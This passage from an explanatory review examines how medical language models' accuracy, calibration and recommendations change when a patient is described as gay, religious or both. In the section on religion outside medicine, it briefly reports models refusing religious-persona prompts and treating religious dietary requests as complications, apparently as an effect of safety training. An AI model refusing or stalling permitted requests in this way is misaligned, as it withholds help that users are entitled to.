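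But the pattern within a model changes when the wording changes slightly. When the researchers replaced "homosexual" with "gay", Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B lost 4.78 points from "gay" alone and only 4.14 from "gay" and "Catholic" together, so the labels no longer compounded. Across the six models tested with "gay", the combined label led to a larger drop than either label alone in 6 of 18 cases, and a larger drop than the two separate drops added together in 2. OpenBioLLM-70B changed in the other direction when the labels were in the opening phrase. All three of its combined labels led to larger drops than "homosexual" alone, and two led to larger drops than the separate drops added together.

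Testoni and Calixto also call the combined effects "idiosyncratic", which fits these numbers much better than a general rule that two labels do more harm than one. Researchers can't predict a model's accuracy with a combined label from its accuracy with each part, so they have good reason to test combinations directly. But these results don't show that gay religious patients usually get worse answers than other gay patients.

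### How models treat religions outside medicine

Testoni and Calixto chose "Muslim" and "atheist" because earlier research had linked both to bias in language models. In the best-known study, from 2021, Abid, Farooqi and Zou asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to complete sentences about people of different faiths. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* that 66% of its completions about Muslims mentioned violence, compared with 5 to 15% for other religious groups. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) reports that researchers still found anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3's successors after safety training.

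Safety training can also make a model refuse to answer. In *Divine LLaMAs* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024), researchers told models to adopt a religious persona, such as a practising Muslim, and name the main emotion they would feel in a given situation. Meta's Llama2-13b refused 56% of these prompts for Jewish personas, 32% for Muslim personas and 6% for Catholic personas. The newer Llama3-8b refused between 7 and 8% for Jewish and Muslim personas, and GPT-4o refused none.

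A refusal on an exam question would count as a wrong answer, so this kind of caution could lower a model's score for Muslim patients even if its medical reasoning were correct. Such refusals probably don't explain the exam results, because unreadable replies were not significantly more common with any label.

More recent studies find that models treat religions differently, but the pattern varies between studies. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), a study of AI financial advice, summarises several of them. In one, models often placed Islam in negative contexts and Hinduism in positive ones. In another, models simulated debates between a Christian, a Hindu, a Muslim and a Jew, and the Christian won disproportionately often in Arabic, English and Russian.

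Israelsen and colleagues tested 20 recent models on religious conversion. Their simulated user had belonged to one faith for life, felt drawn to another and asked for the model's thoughts. Each model was tested on every ordered pair of 14 groups, including both Hinduism to Sikhism and Sikhism to Hinduism. GPT-5.4 rated each reply from 1, strongly discouraging, to 7, strongly encouraging. A model that treated all faiths alike would encourage joining each faith as much as leaving it.

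On average, models encouraged people to join Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism more than to leave them, and did the reverse for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. They encouraged joining and leaving about equally for Sunni and Shiite Islam. Models disagreed most about Buddhism. Israelsen and colleagues don't call every difference bias, since some religions don't seek converts and leaving some has serious consequences.

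These preferences don't match the exam results. Models disfavoured atheism in conversations about conversion, yet the label "atheist" reduced accuracy the least of the three religious labels. The experiments used mostly different models, so the comparison is loose. Still, how a model treats a faith in conversation seems to be a poor predictor of how a patient's stated faith affects its medical answers.

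### Religion in other medical experiments

Exam questions may be a poor test of religious bias, because their answers rarely depend on one's opinion of the patient. Bias can more easily affect decisions about trust, risk or a patient's requests, but very few experiments have tested these.

The largest study is by Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*. They tested ten models on 24 sets of medical comparisons, three of which concerned Buddhism, Islam and Judaism. In one task, the model sorted positive and negative words between two groups. In the other, it wrote short profiles of two people from different groups, then matched one to a positive description and the other to a negative one. In the researchers' example, which is about race, the model writes profiles of a white patient and a Black patient, then labels one "adherent" and the other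 "resistant".

Religion produced a weak bias in the word task, scoring 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Race scored 0.61. In the decision task, religion had the highest score of the six categories, 0.40. The overall decision score was 0.33, and Jia and colleagues report that 66.4% of all decisions followed the stereotype, which is consistent with counting each stereotypical decision as +1 and each opposite decision as −1. On that scale, 0.40 means about 70% of the decisions involving religion went against the marginalised group, compared with 50% for an unbiased model.

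With ten models and 50 prompts per set, there were up to 1,500 decisions about religion, so chance can't explain a split this uneven. Jia and colleagues also report that when patients asked for religious accommodations such as a special diet, models like DeepSeek-Chat often kept to the standard protocol and handled the request as a complication. They suspect that safety training leads models to treat religion as a risky subject.

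This is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that a model would give a Muslim or Jewish patient worse care. The task forced a model to give one of the two patients the negative description, even if it would have treated them identically when asked about each separately. The model also wrote the profiles itself, so there was no fixed case and no unlabelled control. A paired test with real dietary requests would be much more informative.

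*Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which Wang and colleagues had ten models classify mental health conditions. The models generally performed well across genders and ages, but their performance varied with religion and nationality. The 2025 paper gives no figures, so the size of the difference and the faiths involved are unclear.

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a clinician listens to a model that is biased against Muslims. They had 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary presented the man as Muslim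 or didn't mention religion.

Without AI advice, clinicians were no more likely to call the police for Muslim men. The team then trained GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model, to recommend the police more often for Muslim and African-American men. Clinicians who received its recommendations had 1.49 times the odds of calling the police when the man was Muslim, which would raise a rate of 30% to about 39%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.01 to 2.21, so the effect could be very small. For non-experts, the odds ratio was 1.72, with an interval from 1.24 to 2.38.

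Because Adam and colleagues built the bias in, their result doesn't measure how common it is in ordinary models, but it does show that clinicians may not filter it out. The experiment also shows how hard it is to mention a patient's religion without conveying anything else about him. In one summary, the man had taken no drugs or alcohol because he was a practising Muslim, so readers learned both his religion and that he was sober.

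Religion is missing from research on some of the care where it might matter most. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* found that GPT-4o gave biased answers to about a third of questions designed to provoke bias about end-of-life care, but the characteristics it names are age, ethnicity and diagnosis. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, on nursing care text written by language models, focuses on age, sex, location, education and socioeconomic status. There also appears to be no published test of how a model responds when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion, where the patient's belief should change the treatment.

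### Untested faiths and ethnic labels

The exam experiment covers Catholics, Muslims and atheists. It leaves out Protestant and Orthodox Christians, Jews, Hindus, Buddhists, Sikhs, Jehovah's Witnesses and Latter-day Saints, and it doesn't distinguish Sunni from Shiite Muslims. Jia and colleagues add Judaism and Buddhism, but only in forced comparisons. The results for "Catholic" and "Muslim" don't show how models would treat the missing groups, because models treat faiths so unevenly in other settings. Testoni and Calixto also warn that their questions come from a US exam and that identity labels may matter differently elsewhere.

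Ethnic labels such as "Arab" or "Middle Eastern", which several medical studies include, are a poor substitute for a stated religion. They may change the model's answer through other associations, such as nationality, language, migration or diseases that are more common in some populations.

A model may also make inaccurate guesses about a religion that nobody stated. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models to invent profiles of people from only a name or a demographic description. GPT-4o-mini made 46% of the profiles Muslim when given names typical of Black people, far above the real US share, and 80% Jewish when given names typical of white people.

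If a model makes similar guesses about an "Arab" patient, its answer may partly reflect the association with Islam, but the experiment can't show how much. To separate religion from ethnicity, researchers could give a model the same vignette with the patient described as "Arab Christian", "Arab Muslim", "Indonesian Christian" or "Indonesian Muslim". If the answers for Muslims differed from those for Christians in the same way among both Arabs and Indonesians, that would be evidence about religion. A difference between Arabs and Indonesians that appeared in both religions would be evidence about ethnicity.

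## Does the model's confidence still warn of errors?

A model's confidence still helps separate right answers from wrong ones when a case says the patient is gay, but it becomes slightly less reliable in most models. Stating a religion has a smaller effect. The evidence again comes from Testoni and Calixto, who measured each model's confidence alongside its accuracy.

A clinic can use an imperfect model more safely if it knows which answers to distrust. It could accept the model's high-confidence answers and pass the other cases to a doctor, which researchers call deferral. Confident errors are then the most dangerous, because nothing prompts a doctor to check them. Even doctors who read a wrong answer may not catch the error. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which wrong AI suggestions lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points.

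A stricter confidence threshold makes the accepted answers more accurate but sends more cases to doctors. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) tested a system that recommends epilepsy drugs. Only 14% of cases cleared one high threshold, and 97% of the recommendations for those cases were correct.

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions, the system must pass a case to a physician when its complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds" or when information conflicts. The agreement doesn't name a confidence score. About three months after launch, the office wrote on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request.

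A clinic could also let the model choose when to defer, but models do this inconsistently. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found that even very accurate models often answer medical questions despite high uncertainty. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested recent versions of GPT, Gemini and Qwen on 50 synthetic cases, each in four versions with a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the available information. The models could diagnose, ask for one more fact or defer. In 137 of the 200 resulting situations, at least two models chose differently.

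### From ten answers to one score

Testoni and Calixto instead calculated confidence from how well a model's answers to the same question agree. They used semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. In their earlier benchmark of ten open models, reported in *Mind the Gap* (2025), semantic entropy performed best overall among the methods they compared, which included asking a model to rate its own certainty. Its main drawback is that it requires many answers to each question.

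Suppose a question offers osteoarthritis, gout, pseudogout and septic arthritis. In this invented example, a model answers it ten times.

1. Count the answers: eight for osteoarthritis, one for gout, one for pseudogout and none for septic arthritis.
2. Turn the counts into shares: 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.
3. Calculate the entropy, a measure of spread. Multiply each share by its natural logarithm, add the results and reverse the sign. An option with no votes adds nothing, so the total is 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 0.639.
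4. Divide by the largest possible value, ln 4 = 1.386, which occurs when the answers spread evenly over all four options. This gives the normalised entropy, *H* = 0.46.
5. Subtract from 1. The confidence is 1 − *H* = 0.54.

The table shows the confidence for other patterns of votes.

| Votes for the four options | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 9, 1, 0, 0 | 0.77 |
| 8, 2, 0, 0 | 0.64 |
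| 8, 1, 1, 0 | 0.54 |
| 5, 5, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.32 |

This score isn't the probability that an answer is right. An even split between two answers scores 0.50, although at most one of them can be correct. A model that gives the same answer seven times out of ten scores only 0.32 if its other three answers all differ. A clinic with a threshold of 0.4 would accept an answer in the first case and defer the second.

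An answer with a score of 1 can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B, a small model, on the same family of exam questions. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, but the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). No threshold based on agreement can catch these errors. Wang and colleagues exposed some of them by searching for evidence against the shared answer and asking again, because models abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones.

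### Three measures of confidence

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (*c* − *y*)²

Here *c* is the confidence, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with confidence 0.54 adds 0.21 if it is right and 0.29 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with confidence 1 adds the maximum, 1. Lower scores are better, and a model that always had a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25. The Brier score can get worse because the model made more errors or because its confidence became less informative, and the score alone doesn't show which happened.

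Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy more directly. Testoni and Calixto sorted answers into ten bands of confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. If answers in the top band have an average confidence of 95% but only 80% are right, the gap is 15 points. But a model that is right 80% of the time and has a confidence of 80% on every question has an ECE of zero, even though a doctor can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

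AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so halving them all would leave it unchanged, even though far fewer answers would clear a fixed threshold.

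A model can do well on one measure of confidence and badly on another. In *Mind the Gap*, Llama-3.2-3B had the best AUROC of the models compared across specialties but was among the worst calibrated.

Checking whether a model's answers agree is an especially poor way to detect errors when the model repeats a common mistake. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on questions about popular misconceptions. A stereotype could have the same effect if describing a patient as gay leads a model to suggest HIV on nearly every run, because the answers would agree and confidence would stay high. This would explain why GPT-5.1 remained confident when it wrongly attributed a gay patient's kidney failure to HIV.

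### Results for sexual orientation

The table shows what happened when Testoni and Calixto added "The patient identifies as homosexual" to their multiple-choice questions. The absolute Brier changes are approximate because the published starting scores have only two decimal places. The last three columns are in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Brier score with no label | Relative change | Absolute change | Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
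|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.24 | +3.7% | +0.009 | −1.31 | +1.91 | +0.49 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.28 | +3.2% | +0.009 | −2.73 | +1.91 | +1.05 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.21 | +14.1% | +0.030 | −1.75 | +3.57 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20 | +5.1% | +0.010 | −3.43 | +0.81 | −0.70 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.17 | +6.0% | +0.010 | −1.17 | +1.02 | −0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.08 | +29.3% | +0.023 | −2.56 | +1.85 | −2.20 |
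| OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.10 | +32.0% | +0.032 | −5.49 | +1.87 | −3.21 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.12 | +10.8% | +0.013 | −0.13 | +1.49 | −0.93 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.07 | +6.0% | +0.004 | −1.27 | +0.01 | +0.26 |

The Brier score got worse in all nine models, by about 0.016 on average, compared with about 0.007 with "heterosexual". Testoni and Calixto mark the difference between the two labels as significant in six models for the Brier score and in two for accuracy, so the Brier scores are better evidence that models react to the group. One likely reason is that the Brier score draws on all ten answers, which makes it less noisy than the accuracy of a single answer.

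The Brier results also changed little when the researchers tested six models with "gay" instead of "homosexual". Each model's relative increase in Brier score was within four percentage points of its increase with "homosexual".

Confidence usually fell by about as much as accuracy. Across the nine models, average accuracy fell by 2.7 points and average confidence by 2.2, and in seven models the two changes were within a point of each other. This is reassuring, but the averages don't show whether confidence fell on the questions the models newly got wrong.

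GPT-4.1-mini was the clearest exception. Its accuracy fell by 3.05 points, but its average confidence barely moved, from 91.5% to 91.4%. A hospital monitoring only the model's confidence would miss the decline. Its ECE rose by 1.49 points, less than its accuracy fell, partly because the calibration measures are based on the most common of the ten answers, while the accuracy figure is based on one chosen at random.

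Testoni and Calixto also tested four models on 423 questions about psychiatry and substance use, areas where studies have found higher rates of some disorders among gay, lesbian and bisexual people. The two labels had similar effects on these questions. GPT-4.1-mini's Brier score, for example, rose by 11.3% with "heterosexual" and 11.5% with "homosexual". With so few questions, a small difference between the labels would be hard to detect.

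### Religion and combined labels

Naming a religion affected confidence about as much as "heterosexual" did. The table gives averages that weight all nine models equally.

| Label | Brier score, absolute change | Confidence, points | ECE, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heterosexual" | +0.007 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| "Catholic" | +0.004 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| "Muslim" | +0.005 | −1.5 | +0.3 |
| "Atheist" | +0.006 | −0.9 | +0.4 |
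| "Homosexual" | +0.016 | −2.2 | +1.6 |

Some effects in individual models are larger than the averages. The label "Muslim" lowered OpenBioLLM-70B's confidence by 4.4 points but its accuracy by only 2.1 points, so the model would defer more Muslim patients than its extra errors warrant. With GPT-5.1, all three religious labels slightly improved the Brier score, with "Catholic" improving it most, by 6.3%.

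In Testoni and Calixto's results, adding a religion to "homosexual" made the Brier score worse than "homosexual" alone in 11 of 27 comparisons, and the ECE worse in 11. These results don't support their claim that calibration usually suffers more when a case states both orientation and religion. Combining "heterosexual" with a religion also raised Llama-3.1-70B's Brier score, by about 20%, compared with 27 to 32% for "homosexual" plus a religion.

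### Token probabilities and open-ended answers

Researchers can also estimate confidence with less computation, using a single run of the model. Models generate text in short pieces called tokens and calculate a probability for each possible next token. If a model answers "B", researchers can read off the probability it gave to that letter.

Testoni and Calixto also tested four models with a confidence measure other than semantic entropy. When the patient was described as "homosexual", the Brier score, where higher is worse, rose by 23.5% for Llama-3.1-70B and 23.7% for OpenBioLLM-70B, only somewhat less than with semantic entropy. It rose by 5.5% for Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B and hardly changed for Llama-3.2-3B. For the two large models, confidence therefore became a worse guide to errors under both measures.

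Token probabilities can be misleading, particularly in small models. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example from a general multiple-choice test. A very small version of Qwen answered "D" with a token probability of almost 1, but the correct answer was B. When the researchers sampled five answers, they got D, A, B, D and C, which gives a confidence of only 0.04 on the 1 − *H* scale.

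Results were less consistent when Testoni and Calixto removed the answer options.

| Model | Accuracy with no label | Confidence with no label | Confidence change with "homosexual" | Brier score with no label | Brier change with "heterosexual" | Brier change with "homosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.1% | 70.8% | −3.93 | 0.32 | 0.0% | −3.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.5% | 87.9% | −1.60 | 0.38 | −1.6% | +1.0% |
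| GPT-5.1 | 69.3% | 90.2% | −2.29 | 0.24 | −4.4% | +5.3% |

On open-ended questions, Llama-3.1-8B's Brier score improved with the label "homosexual", although its accuracy fell by 3.6 points. The model gets most of these questions wrong, so lower confidence improves its score. GPT-5.1's Brier score got worse by about 0.013, three times as much as on the multiple-choice questions. Testoni and Calixto say that the label reduces calibration on open-ended questions too, but the effect is clear only for GPT-5.1.

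All three models were badly overconfident even without a label. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 21 points for GPT-5.1 and 37 points for Qwen3-30B, though part of the gap may come from the strict marking of open-ended answers. Adding the label "homosexual" widened GPT-5.1's gap by only about 1.5 points.

### Is this a "calibration crisis"?

Testoni and Calixto overstate the effect of identity labels when they call it a "calibration crisis". The increases of 29.3% and 32.0% in Brier score start from very good scores. For Llama-3.1-70B, a 29.3% increase raises the score from 0.08 to roughly 0.10, which is still far better than the 0.20 that Llama-3.1-8B scored with no label.

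The Brier score also usually rises when accuracy falls, even if calibration stays perfect. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.90 on every question and is right 90% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.090. If its confidence and accuracy both fall to 87%, it is still perfectly calibrated, but its score rises 26%, to 0.113.

A rough calculation suggests that lost accuracy explains almost all of the 0.023 increase in Llama-3.1-70B's Brier score. When an answer with confidence *c* goes from right to wrong, its squared error rises from (1 − *c*)² to *c*², a difference of 2*c* − 1. The model's average confidence was 0.86, so each lost question would typically add 0.72 to the total squared error. It lost 2.9% of the questions, which would raise its Brier score by 0.021. This probably overstates the role of accuracy, since models tend to switch answers on questions where their confidence is already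 low.

By the same calculation, lower accuracy explains less than half of the increase in Brier score for Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B. This model also had the largest increase in ECE, so its confidence seems to have become less reliable. For GPT-5.1, lower accuracy is more than enough to explain the higher Brier score. Its ECE rose by only 0.01 points with "homosexual", and its AUROC improved slightly with that label but by 3.67 points with "heterosexual".

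Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in all nine models when the patient was labeled "homosexual", by an average of 1.6 points. That is small compared with some models' ECE without a label, such as Qwen3-4B's 25.8. But it matters more for a well-calibrated model, which a hospital would be more likely to choose. Llama-3.1-70B's ECE rose from 4.9 to 6.7, an increase of more than a third.

These figures also depend on treating 1 − *H* as a probability. A hospital could instead check how often answers with each pattern of votes are right and use that rate as the confidence. If answers with votes of 8, 1 and 1 were right 75% of the time, they would get a confidence of 0.75 instead of 0.54. Testoni and Calixto scored the raw values, so their results don't show how much of the loss would remain after such a correction. A correction based only on unlabelled cases could still fail for gay patients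 if answers with the same pattern of votes were right less often for them.

### What a deferral threshold could do to two groups

Suppose a clinic accepts a model's answer only when at least nine of ten runs agree. In this invented example, the model is tested on 1,000 patients whose notes don't mention orientation and 1,000 otherwise identical patients whose notes say they are gay. It gets 160 cases wrong in the first group and 190 in the second, so its accuracy is 3 percentage points lower for the gay patients.

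| Group | Answers the clinic accepts | Wrong answers among them | Cases the clinic defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No orientation stated | 700 | 35 (5.0%) | 300 |
| Gay, and confidence falls on the new errors | 670 | 35 (5.2%) | 330 |
| Gay, and confidence stays high on the new errors | 700 | 65 (9.3%) | 300 |

If the model's confidence falls below the threshold on the 30 new errors, the clinic accepts no additional wrong answers, but 30 more gay patients must wait for a doctor. If confidence stays high, gay patients get no extra review, and they receive nearly twice as many wrong answers.

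In the second case, deferral lowers both groups' error rates but widens the gap between them. Without deferral, the rates would be 16% and 19%, a difference of 3 points. Among accepted answers, they are 5.0% and 9.3%, a difference of 4.3 points. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that accepting only confident answers can widen such gaps. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that it can also lower accuracy for the groups a model already serves worst.

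Most of the nine models look closer to the first case, because their average confidence fell along with their accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini looks closer to the second. But we can't tell from averages, because the answer depends on how confident the model was in each new error. Testoni and Calixto recognise that a label could make deferral more or less likely, but they don't report how many cases a threshold would defer or how many errors it would miss. They could calculate both from the answers they already collected.

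Extra deferrals may also harm patients in ways other than delay. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians working without a model. If the same happens in ordinary practice, a label that causes needless deferrals could worsen a patient's care even when a doctor makes the final decision.

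## Do models recommend different care for gay, lesbian and bisexual patients?

Language models recommend mental health assessments more often when the patient is labeled gay, lesbian or bisexual, even if the patient has come in with back pain or a cough. These labels have little measurable effect on models' recommendations about urgency, tests or hospital admission. Most of this evidence comes from the emergency-department experiment by Omar and colleagues.

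Several of the effects that abstracts and news reports attribute to "LGBTQIA+" patients concern only transgender patients.

### The Mount Sinai emergency study

The researchers released a first version of the study in October 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote the 500 vignettes, each with an age, a complaint, a short history, examination findings and vital signs. Two physicians reviewed 200 of them, and fewer than 5% needed changes. The researchers left Claude out of the test because it had written the vignettes.

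One of Omar and colleagues' vignettes describes a 45-year-old patient with lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. In the labelled copies, the label replaces the word "patient" in the opening phrase. In Testoni and Calixto's exam questions, a label in that position lowered accuracy less than a separate sentence did. Omar and colleagues didn't try other positions or wordings, so their results don't show whether position also affects recommendations.

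The nine models gave 432,000 answers to the four questions about urgency, testing, treatment setting and mental health assessment. Each model answered each question only once per version, so the results include some random variation that the study didn't measure.

A larger version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair*, it tested nine models on 1,000 cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare* adds that half of the cases came from real patients, and that the 32 backgrounds were 31 identities and an unlabelled control. Four answers from each model for every case and background would total only 1.15 million, so the models must have answered additional questions or answered some more than once.

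Adding real cases was useful because a vignette written by a language model may be tidier than a real note. The main pattern was the same in both versions of the study.

### Which recommendations changed

The table gives each model's bias score from the 2024 version, which measures how far its answers for labelled patients were from its answers for the control. The scores are averages over all 23 labels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

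| Model | Urgency | Testing | Treatment setting | Mental health assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-72B | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 22.2 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 11.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 8.7 |
| Phi-3-medium | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
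| Gemma-2-9B | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The average score for mental health assessment is 12.7%, about nine times the average for urgency or treatment setting. The scores for the first three questions are so low that they may be mostly noise. The bias score ignores the direction of a difference, so random differences can't cancel out. If a model said "yes" half the time, chance alone would make two unrelated sets of 500 answers differ by about 2.5 points on average. Answers to copies of the same vignette should differ less than that, but a score near 1% is still weak evidence of bias.

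Omar and colleagues conclude that model size doesn't affect these biases. The table supports this in that larger models weren't consistently better or worse. The larger model had the higher mental health score in the Qwen and Gemma families and the lower one in the Llama and Phi families. But scores varied greatly between models, and Qwen-2-72B's was 11 times Gemma-2-9B's.

These scores average over labels for race, income, housing, gender identity and sexual orientation, so they don't show how models responded to gay patients. The researchers estimated each label's effect separately, using a regression that pooled the nine models. The table lists the labels with significant effects.

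| Question | Labels that raised the score | Labels that lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Black, Native American, unhoused, transgender man, transgender woman | None |
| Testing | High-income | Low-income |
| Treatment setting | Arab, Middle Eastern, Black, unhoused, transgender man, transgender woman | Middle-income, student |
| Mental health assessment | Gay/lesbian, bisexual, unhoused, transgender man, transgender woman | None |

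The "gay/lesbian" and "bisexual" labels appear only in the last row. According to the study's abstract, LGBTQIA+ patients were also more likely to be recommended urgent care and invasive procedures, but in this regression that was true only of transgender patients. The regression detected increases in urgency as small as 1.5 percentage points for other groups, so it would probably have detected a much larger effect for gay or bisexual patients.

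The significant increases for mental health assessment ranged from 2.5 to 32.2 percentage points. The study's text doesn't list which labels produced the smallest and largest increases.

It does give one figure for bisexual patients. Qwen-2-72B's mental health score was 36.4% higher for them than for the control. For comparison, GPT-4o's score was 40.6% higher for transgender men and 73.3% higher for unhoused patients.

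The direction of the effect is clear, but its size for any one label is uncertain because these percentages are hard to convert into numbers of patients. The paper reports the 36.4% alongside a second figure, 0.528, which appears to be the difference between the two average scores. The two figures are consistent if the researchers counted "not indicated" as 1 and "indicated" as 2. In that case, Qwen-2-72B recommended an assessment for about 45% of unlabelled patients and 98% of bisexual patients. But the same calculation gives two different rates for unlabelled patients with GPT-4o, 15% and 44%, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong or calculated in another way.

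The researchers also looked at cases in which at least five of the nine models recommended an assessment for a labelled patient but not for the control. In all five examples they published, the "gay/lesbian" label triggered the change, including for the patient who had lifted a heavy box and a 60-year-old with a fever and a cough. "Bisexual" triggered it in three and "heterosexual" in four, so the models may not be reacting to the specific group.

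Two physicians reviewed these cases and found no reason for a mental health assessment. This is good evidence that the additional recommendations were unnecessary. But the review covered only cases that most models had handled differently, so it can't show how often the models were wrong overall.

### "32% more" and "six to seven times"

The two versions of the study describe the effect on mental health assessments very differently. The 2024 version reports that models recommended these assessments about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual patients and the control. According to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), the journal version's abstract reports that models recommended them "approximately six to seven times more often than clinically indicated" for some LGBTQIA+ subgroups.

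Both can be true because they use different baselines. The first compares the same models' recommendations for labelled and unlabelled patients, while the second compares the models' recommendations with a baseline derived from physicians' judgements. The abstract mentions both baselines but doesn't give the physicians' rate or explain how it was derived.

In an invented example, physicians think 10% of patients need an assessment, but a model recommends one for 50% of unlabelled patients and 66% of gay patients.

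| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gay patients with unlabelled patients | 66 / 50 | 1.32 times, or 32% more |
| Gay patients with the physicians' rate | 66 / 10 | 6.6 times |
| Unlabelled patients with the physicians' rate | 50 / 10 | 5 times |

Here, the model recommends far too many assessments for everyone. Its rate for gay patients is 56 percentage points above the physicians' rate, and the label accounts for only 16 of those points. A multiple of six or seven therefore doesn't measure the effect of the label unless it is compared with the multiple for unlabelled patients.

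The actual figures can't be combined this neatly because the journal version used more cases, and its multiple applies only to certain subgroups, while the 32% covers all LGBTQIA+ patients. The 32% may also be a difference in percentage points, since the largest increase in the regression was 32.2 points.

Later papers have confused the two baselines. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* says that LGBTQIA+ subgroups received these recommendations six to seven times more often "than other groups", which would be a much larger difference between patients than the study reported.

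The journal version's other claims are easier to interpret. The main differences it reports remained after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, a step the 2024 version doesn't describe. The researchers also judged that clinical reasoning and guidelines didn't support differences of that size.

A later experiment, *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI*, put the same four questions to OpenEvidence, a clinical platform that many US doctors use, on 100 emergency cases with 20 labels. OpenEvidence recommended mental health screening in 9% of responses for unlabelled patients, 22 to 24% for transgender patients, 47% for Black transgender women and 78 to 87% for unhoused patients. Its answers on urgency, tests and treatment were consistent. The abstract doesn't give a separate rate for gay or bisexual patients.

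### Pain, bowel symptoms, dizziness and clinical trials

Researchers have since used the same kind of experiment to study other medical decisions. Each of the four studies below used an unlabelled control and 33 labelled versions of every case.

| Topic | Cases | Models | What the models judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute pain | 1,000 | 10 | Ten questions on treatment, risk and follow-up | 3,400,000 |
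| Bowel and stomach symptoms | 100 | 10 | Type of disease, tests, endoscopy, mental health referral | 136,000 |
| Dizziness | 100 | 12 | Cause, admission, brain imaging, bedside examination, mental health referral | 2,040,000 |
| Clinical trial screening | 15 for each of 58 trials | 9 | Eligibility and four other ratings | 5,324,400 |

*LLM-Guided Pain Management* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) provides the most information about sexual orientation. It tested whether models recommend opioids, strong painkillers that can cause addiction, more readily for some patients. Half of the vignettes involved cancer pain and half other acute pain, such as pain from kidney stones or injuries.

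In the cases without cancer, the odds that the models recommended an opioid were 1.31 times as high for Black gay or lesbian patients as for the control, and 1.21 times as high for White gay or lesbian patients. Both differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models rated the patients' pain almost identically whatever the label, so differences in perceived pain don't explain the additional opioid recommendations.

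The effect was smaller than these odds ratios suggest. Models recommended opioids for about 38% of unlabelled patients and 41% of the labelled group with the highest rate, so neither gay label can have raised the overall rate by more than about three percentage points. The odds ratios are larger because they estimate the change within a given vignette. In many vignettes the answer is the same for every label, so a label can noticeably change the odds in borderline cases and still hardly affect the overall rate.

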